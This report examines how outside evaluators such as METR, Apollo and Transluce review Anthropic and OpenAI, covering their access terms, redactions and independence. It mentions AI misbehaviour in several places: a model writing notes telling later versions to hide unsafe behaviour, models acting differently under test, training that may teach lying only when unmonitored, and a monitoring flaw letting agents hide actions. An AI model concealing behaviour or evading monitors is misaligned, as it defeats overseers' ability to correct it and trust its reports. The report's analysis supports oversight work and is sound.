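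In its summary of the review, METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. An evaluator reviewing the same argument before release would not have had months of public use to rely on.

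Anthropic could have vetoed both reviews, but it let METR publish an unfavourable finding and an admission that one of its experiments on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its rights to remove everything embarrassing, but weaker evidence that the veto had no effect, because METR knew about it while writing. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout both reviews, that it was reviewing the documents, so people would have noticed if a review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

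METR handled the revisions well by publishing reviews of both the original and the revised documents and advising readers to use the reviews of the originals. If it had published only the second set, outsiders would not have known how much Anthropic had needed to fix. Readers still have to trust METR about some of what happened in private. For example, Anthropic explained to METR why Opus 4.6 refuses to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR found the explanation good enough to drop a criticism, but did not publish the explanation.

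### The Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated more freedom for its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot in early 2026. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits after they commented.

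Under this arrangement, a company could keep confidential facts out of the report but could not stop METR from publishing its overall conclusion. Covering four companies at once probably helped too, since no single company could claim the report as its own.

But any company could leave the pilot without explanation before it approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked its private report, readers would not know. Letting companies leave silently could therefore distort what the public learns in the same way as an approval right.

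Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed these redactions only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this was a subjective decision and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR is unusually frank about how much it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. It often chose not to contest redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided obvious comparisons between companies. Leaving out claims it could not defend was good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because customers and regulators might want to know which company monitors its AI agents best.

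### Why evaluators need to talk to employees

An evaluator can read how a company's testing is supposed to work, but often has to ask employees how it works in practice. For example, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, the members wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could be released on time. An evaluator who read only the models' transcripts would not have found that exchange.

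Employees can also tell an evaluator where to look. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack, but needed six days over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. An employee can save an evaluator a lot of time, but has to feel safe saying that the company has handed over too little.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

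OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the most detailed account. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source and suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked the researchers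 to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before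 sharing it.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety leadership, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had received access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she later asked. They say she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

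OpenAI says the researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they did so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details publicly.

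Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, and that Korbak's job included working with METR. There is no public evidence for either side's central claim, that any of the three leaked a secret or that OpenAI would have kept them if they had been quieter about safety. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is sceptical of OpenAI but accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons not to say more. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

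The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators even if they were justified. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be understandable, since employees cannot tell which conduct led to the dismissals. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI named METR as an embedded evaluator in November.

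### What protection both sides need

The information OpenAI was trying to protect also mattered for safety. If a model's design hides its reasoning, competitors may want to copy the design, and evaluators need to know that one of their best ways to catch deception has become weaker. A general rule against sharing "sensitive information" does not settle what an employee should say when an evaluator asks about such a design.

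Developers should therefore put the limits in writing. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. Listing the excluded categories lets employees talk about everything else without guessing. If an evaluator thinks an excluded topic is essential, a senior person outside the product teams could decide how much to reveal, and the evaluator should be able to report a refusal.

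Employees also need to be able to talk to evaluators without a manager present. The companies have discussed having their staff watch evaluators work, which might protect trade secrets but would also let the staff see who complains. The developer should promise not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions within the written limits. If it dismisses someone over contact with an evaluator, it should give specific written reasons and allow an appeal to someone outside management. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could hear the appeal.

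The developer also needs protection from leaks. A dishonest employee could pass secrets to a competitor and call it safety work, and disappearing messages make that hard to investigate. The two sides should agree on an approved channel that keeps records. But if managers can read those records freely, the channel will be useless for complaints. An independent person could hold the records and open them only given specific evidence of a leak. Evaluators should limit who sees confidential information, as METR does, and accept penalties if they reveal it.

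### Researchers without a contract

Many people test AI models as ordinary customers, bound only by the developer's terms of use. They can usually publish without asking permission, but if those terms forbid attacks on safeguards, they risk losing their accounts or being sued. Some may keep useful findings private because of that risk, especially if they have no legal department.

A legal safe harbour would remove the threat of the developer suing researchers for good-faith testing. To be useful, it should come with a promise not to close their accounts for the same work, because researchers who lose access can't check a result or test the next model. The developer can reasonably set conditions, such as a ban on accessing other users' data and a short period to fix dangerous flaws before publication. It should not withhold protection because it dislikes the findings, since that would give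 it a right to approve what people publish even if they never signed a contract.

A company's promise cannot bind prosecutors, so broader protection would require legislation. A safe harbour would have protected someone who found a jailbreak in a public product, but it gives researchers no access to internal models, documents or employees, so it would not have helped anyone discover the missing answer in Anthropic's survey.

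## Placing evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, with access to internal models, records and people. This lets them see at least some of how the developer trained the model and what its staff argued about before releasing it, which people who test the public product cannot see. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced agreements of this kind in autumn 2026, on very different terms.

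### Why test more than the finished model

A finished model may give no sign of a problem that was obvious during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an example that OpenAI published, in which GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes during training that told later versions of itself to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with the training records could find out when these notes first appeared, which rewards might have encouraged them and what OpenAI did next. Without those records, the evaluator could detect the problem only if the final model misbehaved during a test, and Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them.

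Training can also remove evidence of a model's misbehavior. Suppose a developer notices a model lying about its mistakes and trains it until the lies no longer appear. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to lie only when the monitors won't notice, and a test before release might not distinguish the two. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes examining a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training may have suppressed signs of something worse. METR also wants to assess whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research, and none of these questions can be answered well from outside the company.

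Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that some harm could occur before there is a finished model to test. Other risks come from a company's procedures. When OpenAI's responders noticed suspicious agent activity before the attack on Hugging Face, they said it was unnecessary to stop the evaluation. No test of a model would have revealed that advice. An evaluator inside the company could check whether warnings reach someone with the authority to act, and whether managers ignore them when a launch is close.

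Anthropic adds that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators can see this material and publish their evidence and reasoning about the risks. Readers then have to trust the evaluators about whatever stays confidential.

There is also an economic argument for using outsiders. Apollo Research points out that understanding how scheming emerges takes different skills from building models, and that detecting it does little to set one company's products apart from another's. A specialist organisation could gather the experts and spread the cost of their research over several developers. Apollo says this would work only if outside reviews of training runs became normal practice, rather than a one-off arrangement with a single cooperative developer. It names two obstacles. Reviewers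 would need access to some of the world's most sensitive intellectual property, and the methods were unsettled because nobody had yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners goes

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. According to the French technology site Clubic, the company argues that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. Regulators therefore place examiners inside the bank to notice in time if it takes risks that could threaten the public. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

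The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on power. Examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't choose them or refuse to let them in. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. If METR found a serious danger, it could tell the public, but Anthropic could legally carry on as before unless some other rule stopped it.

Bank examiners also work in much larger numbers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says of METR's team, though he would rather have them there than not.

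Examiners can also hold a bank to detailed rules, such as how much capital it must keep against losses. But there is no agreed limit on how often a developer's agents may break out of a test environment, so embedded evaluators have to argue for their own standard as well as measure the developer against it.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators are supposed to publish, so they may do more to inform the public than bank examiners, who usually report in confidence to the regulator and the bank.

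### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide explains that this would let them observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

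Sam Altman responded that day by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. NPR quotes the pledge as offering "employee-like access" to internal company systems.

That phrase is vague, because employees of the same company have access to different information. An engineer on the training team may know a model's architecture in detail, while someone on the policy team may know almost nothing about it. METR suggested a more useful standard in October. According to Mother Jones, its evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure for experiments on unreleased models as an employee who studies similar questions. This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

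### METR at Anthropic, and the three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

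Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to evaluators. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a risk assessment needs them. These details matter because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read.

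METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are an improvement on those for METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which the company could block.

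The day before the announcement, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms on redactions largely satisfy the last request. Neither CNA nor Clubic mentions a right to private interviews or a publication deadline.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will start with much less. The company is developing three tiers:

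- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and need its approval to publish.
- In the second tier they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second. METR is the only organisation in it.

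SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is to do red teaming, assess whether models behave as intended and test safeguards. Accenture also sells services built on Claude. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

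A trial period is a reasonable way to test whether an evaluator can keep secrets and has the skills and staff for the work. But Anthropic judges both and decides whether the evaluator moves up a tier. It could make the system fairer by publishing the criteria for each tier and explaining its decision after every trial.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each covers a particular piece of work, with its own terms.

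Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage it, that strong tests and red teaming do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The agreement limits Apollo to specific models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold material because it is unfavourable.

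METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misalignment and an analysis of internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have agreed only provisionally on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

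Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems. thezvi compares this to contract work. It could make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an inspection. thezvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

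The table compares these agreements with METR's work at Anthropic. Most of OpenAI's and Apollo's terms come from their announcements, as quoted by thezvi. "Not stated" means that neither the quoted announcements nor the press coverage gives the term.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Not stated; began by 15 October | Four months; start date not stated | Not stated | Six weeks from early December | Not stated |
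| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Material seen | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exclusions | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data, test results and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Model internals; otherwise only "deep access" |
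| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest others | Not stated | Researchers who can explain the material | Works with OpenAI's researchers; limits not stated |
| Payment | None | Not stated; Apollo usually charges a market price | None | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Not stated |
| Who approves the evaluator's personnel | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI | Not stated |
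| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Unreleased models | No separate rule stated | Access to some; publication rule not stated | Not stated | Access to at least one; no public results on internal-only models | Not stated |
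| Escalation | Public challenge to redactions; internal route not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI contact, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee | Not stated |
| Planned output | Public risk assessments | Two public reports | Findings published after redaction | Public report, and an unredacted version for the Committee | Findings for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |

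The limit on what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees could matter more than the redactions. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. If Apollo has the logs for that week, it can check them and publish what it finds, but if they fall outside the agreed scope, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

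OpenAI has some reason to want this rule, since an employee's offhand remark may be wrong. But the rule also lets the company withhold the kind of fact that an evaluator embeds itself to learn. Apollo could weaken that power by asking for confirmation in writing and publishing the number of requests OpenAI declined.

### Transluce's terms, one by one

Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms, which makes its pilot a useful example of how an embedded assessment works.

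Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026, including Christmas and New Year. They will assess the tests OpenAI runs late in a model's development to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside the company, and can read the models' raw reasoning and run some of their own tests. They will also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases.

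Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is one of the best terms in the agreement because making refusals public discourages them.

Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace, so Transluce depends on the company for nearly everything it needs to do the work.

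OpenAI must approve each member of the team before the pilot starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check people before showing them unreleased models. But OpenAI could also use a broad approval right to exclude a well-known critic. It could reduce suspicion of this by giving Transluce written reasons for each rejection and letting it publish the number of people rejected.

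If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, it can raise concerns with the Committee directly.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. The second category is broad, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

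The other restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive answers from a released model but only 40% from a more capable internal one. The public report could include only the first figure, which would make the tests look much better than they are. Much of the case for embedding evaluators rests on risks from unreleased models, so this restriction keeps some of the most valuable findings from the public. It is also unclear whether Transluce could publish the withheld results if OpenAI later released the model.

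The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, so in this example the Committee would see both figures. It could then demand better tests before OpenAI relies on them to release the internal model. This protects the public only if the Committee reads the report closely and acts on it, which outsiders would have trouble checking.

Finally, Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations.

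### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Critics say the same of OpenAI's whole programme.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore could not discuss a problem in depth with Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge, and OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over how they had shared information.

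According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These would show what employees worried about at the time, while interviews depend on what employees remember and are willing to say. But Slack also contains personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety. A developer could let evaluators read only the channels of its safety, security and training teams, which would provide much of the benefit.

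thezvi has a different objection, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors will study models, tests and monitors, so they might see a broken promise only by accident. Given what preceded the Hugging Face attack, this is probably the most serious gap.

Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, said that embedded auditing cannot achieve its purpose if the company merely hires auditors "to do a specific job" and does not give them an employee's access. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had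 a good answer. Both men are in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. Different terms are not necessarily a fault, because a study of training runs needs different material from a review of tests. It would be more worrying if OpenAI gave a more critical evaluator worse terms for the same work, but the published terms do not show that.

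OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time" and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Assessors also have a process, it said, for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

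OpenAI is right that standards do not exist, which explains why it might want to start with short pilots but not why the access is so much narrower than Altman promised. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards a month earlier and still gave METR a general remit. OpenAI may have had other reasons for caution, such as the security failures it was still fixing, but it did not give them in its reply to NPR.

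The pilots are still worth doing, because a team that spends four months on four well-defined claims may learn more about them than a team that is free to look at everything. But the four assessments are too narrow to be treated as a general inspection of OpenAI.

### Sympathy with the hosts

Evaluators who work inside a company tend to start seeing things the way its employees do. They eat lunch with the employees, hear how hard the work is and learn that most people there mean well, which makes it harder to write that the work is inadequate. Embedded evaluators know more than outsiders, but they may also absorb the company's assumptions without noticing. For example, they may come to see a certain kind of incident as normal when it should surprise them.

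METR and Anthropic were close before the embedding began, which makes METR's team useful sooner. There is no public evidence that this familiarity has softened the team's findings. But putting METR's staff in Anthropic's offices will not correct any mistaken belief the two share about where the danger lies.

Anthropic's precautions against leaks could increase the risk that METR's embedded team becomes too friendly with the company. The team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. The colleagues best placed to notice the problem therefore cannot read the team's evidence. METR could have one or two senior people outside the company accept the same confidentiality rules and challenge the team's conclusions before publication.

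Rotating staff, as bank regulators do, would also help. But a newcomer might need weeks to learn a developer's systems, so rotation makes little sense for a six-week pilot. It becomes more important as embedding becomes permanent.

### Carrying secrets between rivals

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could reveal one company's secrets to the other, even unintentionally. An evaluator who has seen how one developer solved a training problem will find it hard to ignore that solution when discussing the same problem with a competitor.

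OpenAI and Anthropic have tried different precautions. In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers were accompanied on site and that the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises. Anthropic relies more on binding agreements, on keeping METR's team separate and on excluding model architecture.

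Escorts and locked-down devices can stop evaluators from copying files, but not from remembering ideas. Using a separate team for each developer does more to keep remembered ideas from reaching a competitor, as long as people do not move from one developer to the next too soon. Separate teams require more staff, which is difficult for small organisations.

Apollo's economic argument depends on evaluators pooling expertise across developers, so too much separation would undermine it. Evaluators should be able to take general lessons from one developer to another, such as a better way to search transcripts for deception, but not training methods. Some cases will be hard to classify, so the contract should name someone who can decide quickly whether an evaluator may reuse a technique elsewhere.

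Evaluators may also learn things that affect a company's share price, such as an undisclosed incident or a delayed model, and could profit from trading on them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* said in November that Anthropic planned to go public later that month. Anthropic already says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company. A sensible rule would also bar embedded staff from trading shares in the developer's competitors and main suppliers.

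### Too few people for the material

Krell warns that evaluators with employee-level access will also have as many documents to read as an employee does. A team of six that tries to read risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up, and some things will go unreviewed.

A rough calculation shows how large the gap is. When Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems, it went through about 481 million transcripts. Suppose six people each read one transcript every half hour, eight hours a day, for 30 working days:

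6 × 16 × 30 = 2,880 transcripts

If the team reads 2,880 transcripts chosen at random and finds no problem, it can be 95% confident only that the problem occurs in fewer than about one in 960 transcripts. That would still allow about 500,000 cases among 481 million transcripts. The limit comes from the chance of finding no cases in the sample, which is (1 − r)^2,880 if a fraction r of all transcripts contain the problem, and which falls to 5% when r is about 0.001.

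Evaluators can do better by searching where problems are likely, such as in transcripts that a monitor has flagged. They can also use AI to read for them. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI, so they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

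Even a fairly accurate AI reader could produce more false alarms than a small team could check. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 481 million transcripts, six people reading at the same speed would need about 20 years to check the 481,000 false alarms. Evaluators who use the developer's own model to read the transcripts also depend on the kind of system they are supposed to examine.

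The quickest way for evaluators to find what they need is often to ask an employee who knows where to look. "They help you find your blind spots," as Von Arx put it. Restricting contact with staff therefore harms an evaluation most when the team is small. A developer that admits only a few evaluators should give them more freedom to talk to staff, and Krell is right that the number of evaluators should grow as models become more capable.

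### Early results

The summer pilot at OpenAI gives the first indication of what embedded evaluators can find. The nonprofits METR and Redwood found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Outsiders with access only to the public product could not have tested this internal system. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the nonprofits had not verified the fixes.

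OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. The November agreements are better in this respect because Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions.

On 5 November, METR published a report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it, but it still gives an idea of what deep access can produce. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason. Outsiders could have measured the released models,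 but not the unreleased ones or their effect on the company's research.

Anthropic redacted a lot of the report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern, since speed was the main worry in the report. But the redactions also mean readers have to take the central estimate largely on trust, and METR's own team had some disagreements and uncertainty about it.

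Transluce's pilot at OpenAI should end in mid-January 2027. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with an assessment of about eight weeks, in which Transluce would have access to more models and to information about how test results influence release decisions. They had not settled the details as of November. OpenAI has promised to deepen access, and an early test of that promise will be whether it goes ahead with the second assessment and on what terms.

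## Judging whether an outside evaluation was independent

Most people see an outside evaluation only as a finished report or a paragraph in a system card, and never see the contracts behind it. These accounts often call the work "independent", which can mean that the evaluator took no money from the developer, that it chose its own methods, or only that its staff don't work for the developer. Readers can learn more by asking who controlled each part of the work.

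### Six questions about control

- Who chose the evaluator? It was usually the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims depend "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. That goes too far for public products, which anyone can test, but it is close to the truth for unreleased models.
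- Who set the questions? An evaluator can answer every question honestly and never get to the one that matters most.
- Who controlled access? Whoever decides which models, records and employees the evaluator sees can also decide what it is able to find.
- Who paid? Free computing and other business between the two organisations count as well as fees.
- Who could edit the report? A right to comment is much weaker than a right to redact or veto.
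- Who could end the work? A developer that can withdraw access after the first worrying result can leave a finding half-proved.

One bad answer can outweigh several good ones, so the answers can't simply be added up into a score. For example, an unpaid evaluator that uses its own methods is not much use to the public if the developer can block its report.

How much a bad answer matters also depends on what the evaluator found. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model's safeguards work. If they do, any evaluator will write a favourable report 90% of the time. If they don't, an independent evaluator will still write a favourable report 20% of the time, because it misses the flaw. One that depends on the developer will do so 60% of the time, because it also softens what it finds. With these invented numbers, a reader should conclude:

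| After reading | Independent evaluator | Dependent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A favourable report | 82% chance that the safeguards work | 60% chance that they work |
| An unfavourable report | 89% chance that they fail | 80% chance that they fail |

Good news from a dependent evaluator is therefore weak evidence, but its bad news is worth almost as much as anyone else's.

### Independence, competence and access

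An evaluator can be independent without being competent. For example, a new public body with guaranteed funding might have no ties to any developer and still not know how to draw out a model's abilities. EU officials treat independence and competence as separate requirements, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on both.

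An evaluator can have deep access without being independent. Goodfire studies the internals of OpenAI's models, but mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. A customer who breaks a public chatbot's safeguards may be skilled and have no ties to the developer, but cannot evaluate the developer's unreleased models.

Developers sometimes use "independence" more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists "methodological independence" as one benefit of outside assessment, which means testing a claim in a different way from the developer. Even a consultant who earns all their income from that developer could provide this.

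A report by a competent team with deep access can also be hard to check. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic's pace of progress is an example. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented", but Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates.

Even an evaluator with all these strengths can misjudge how a model will behave in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test settings.

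### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. It sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports. SecureBio, a forum member that helped develop AEF-1, groups its practices under the standard's main aims: enough access and resources, few conflicts of interest, freedom in the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

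Some parts of AEF-1 are conditions, such as the rule that the developer must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Others only require disclosure, so an evaluator may have a conflict of interest, disclose it and still comply. Readers of a report that follows AEF-1 should therefore check the disclosures before judging how independent the evaluation was.

SecureBio's practices show what following the AEF-1 standard can involve. It asks for versions of the model without safeguards and says in its public report if its access was insufficient. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, and discloses whether they did. Developers can have confidential business information redacted, but cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio goes beyond the standard by keeping a holdout set of test questions to itself.

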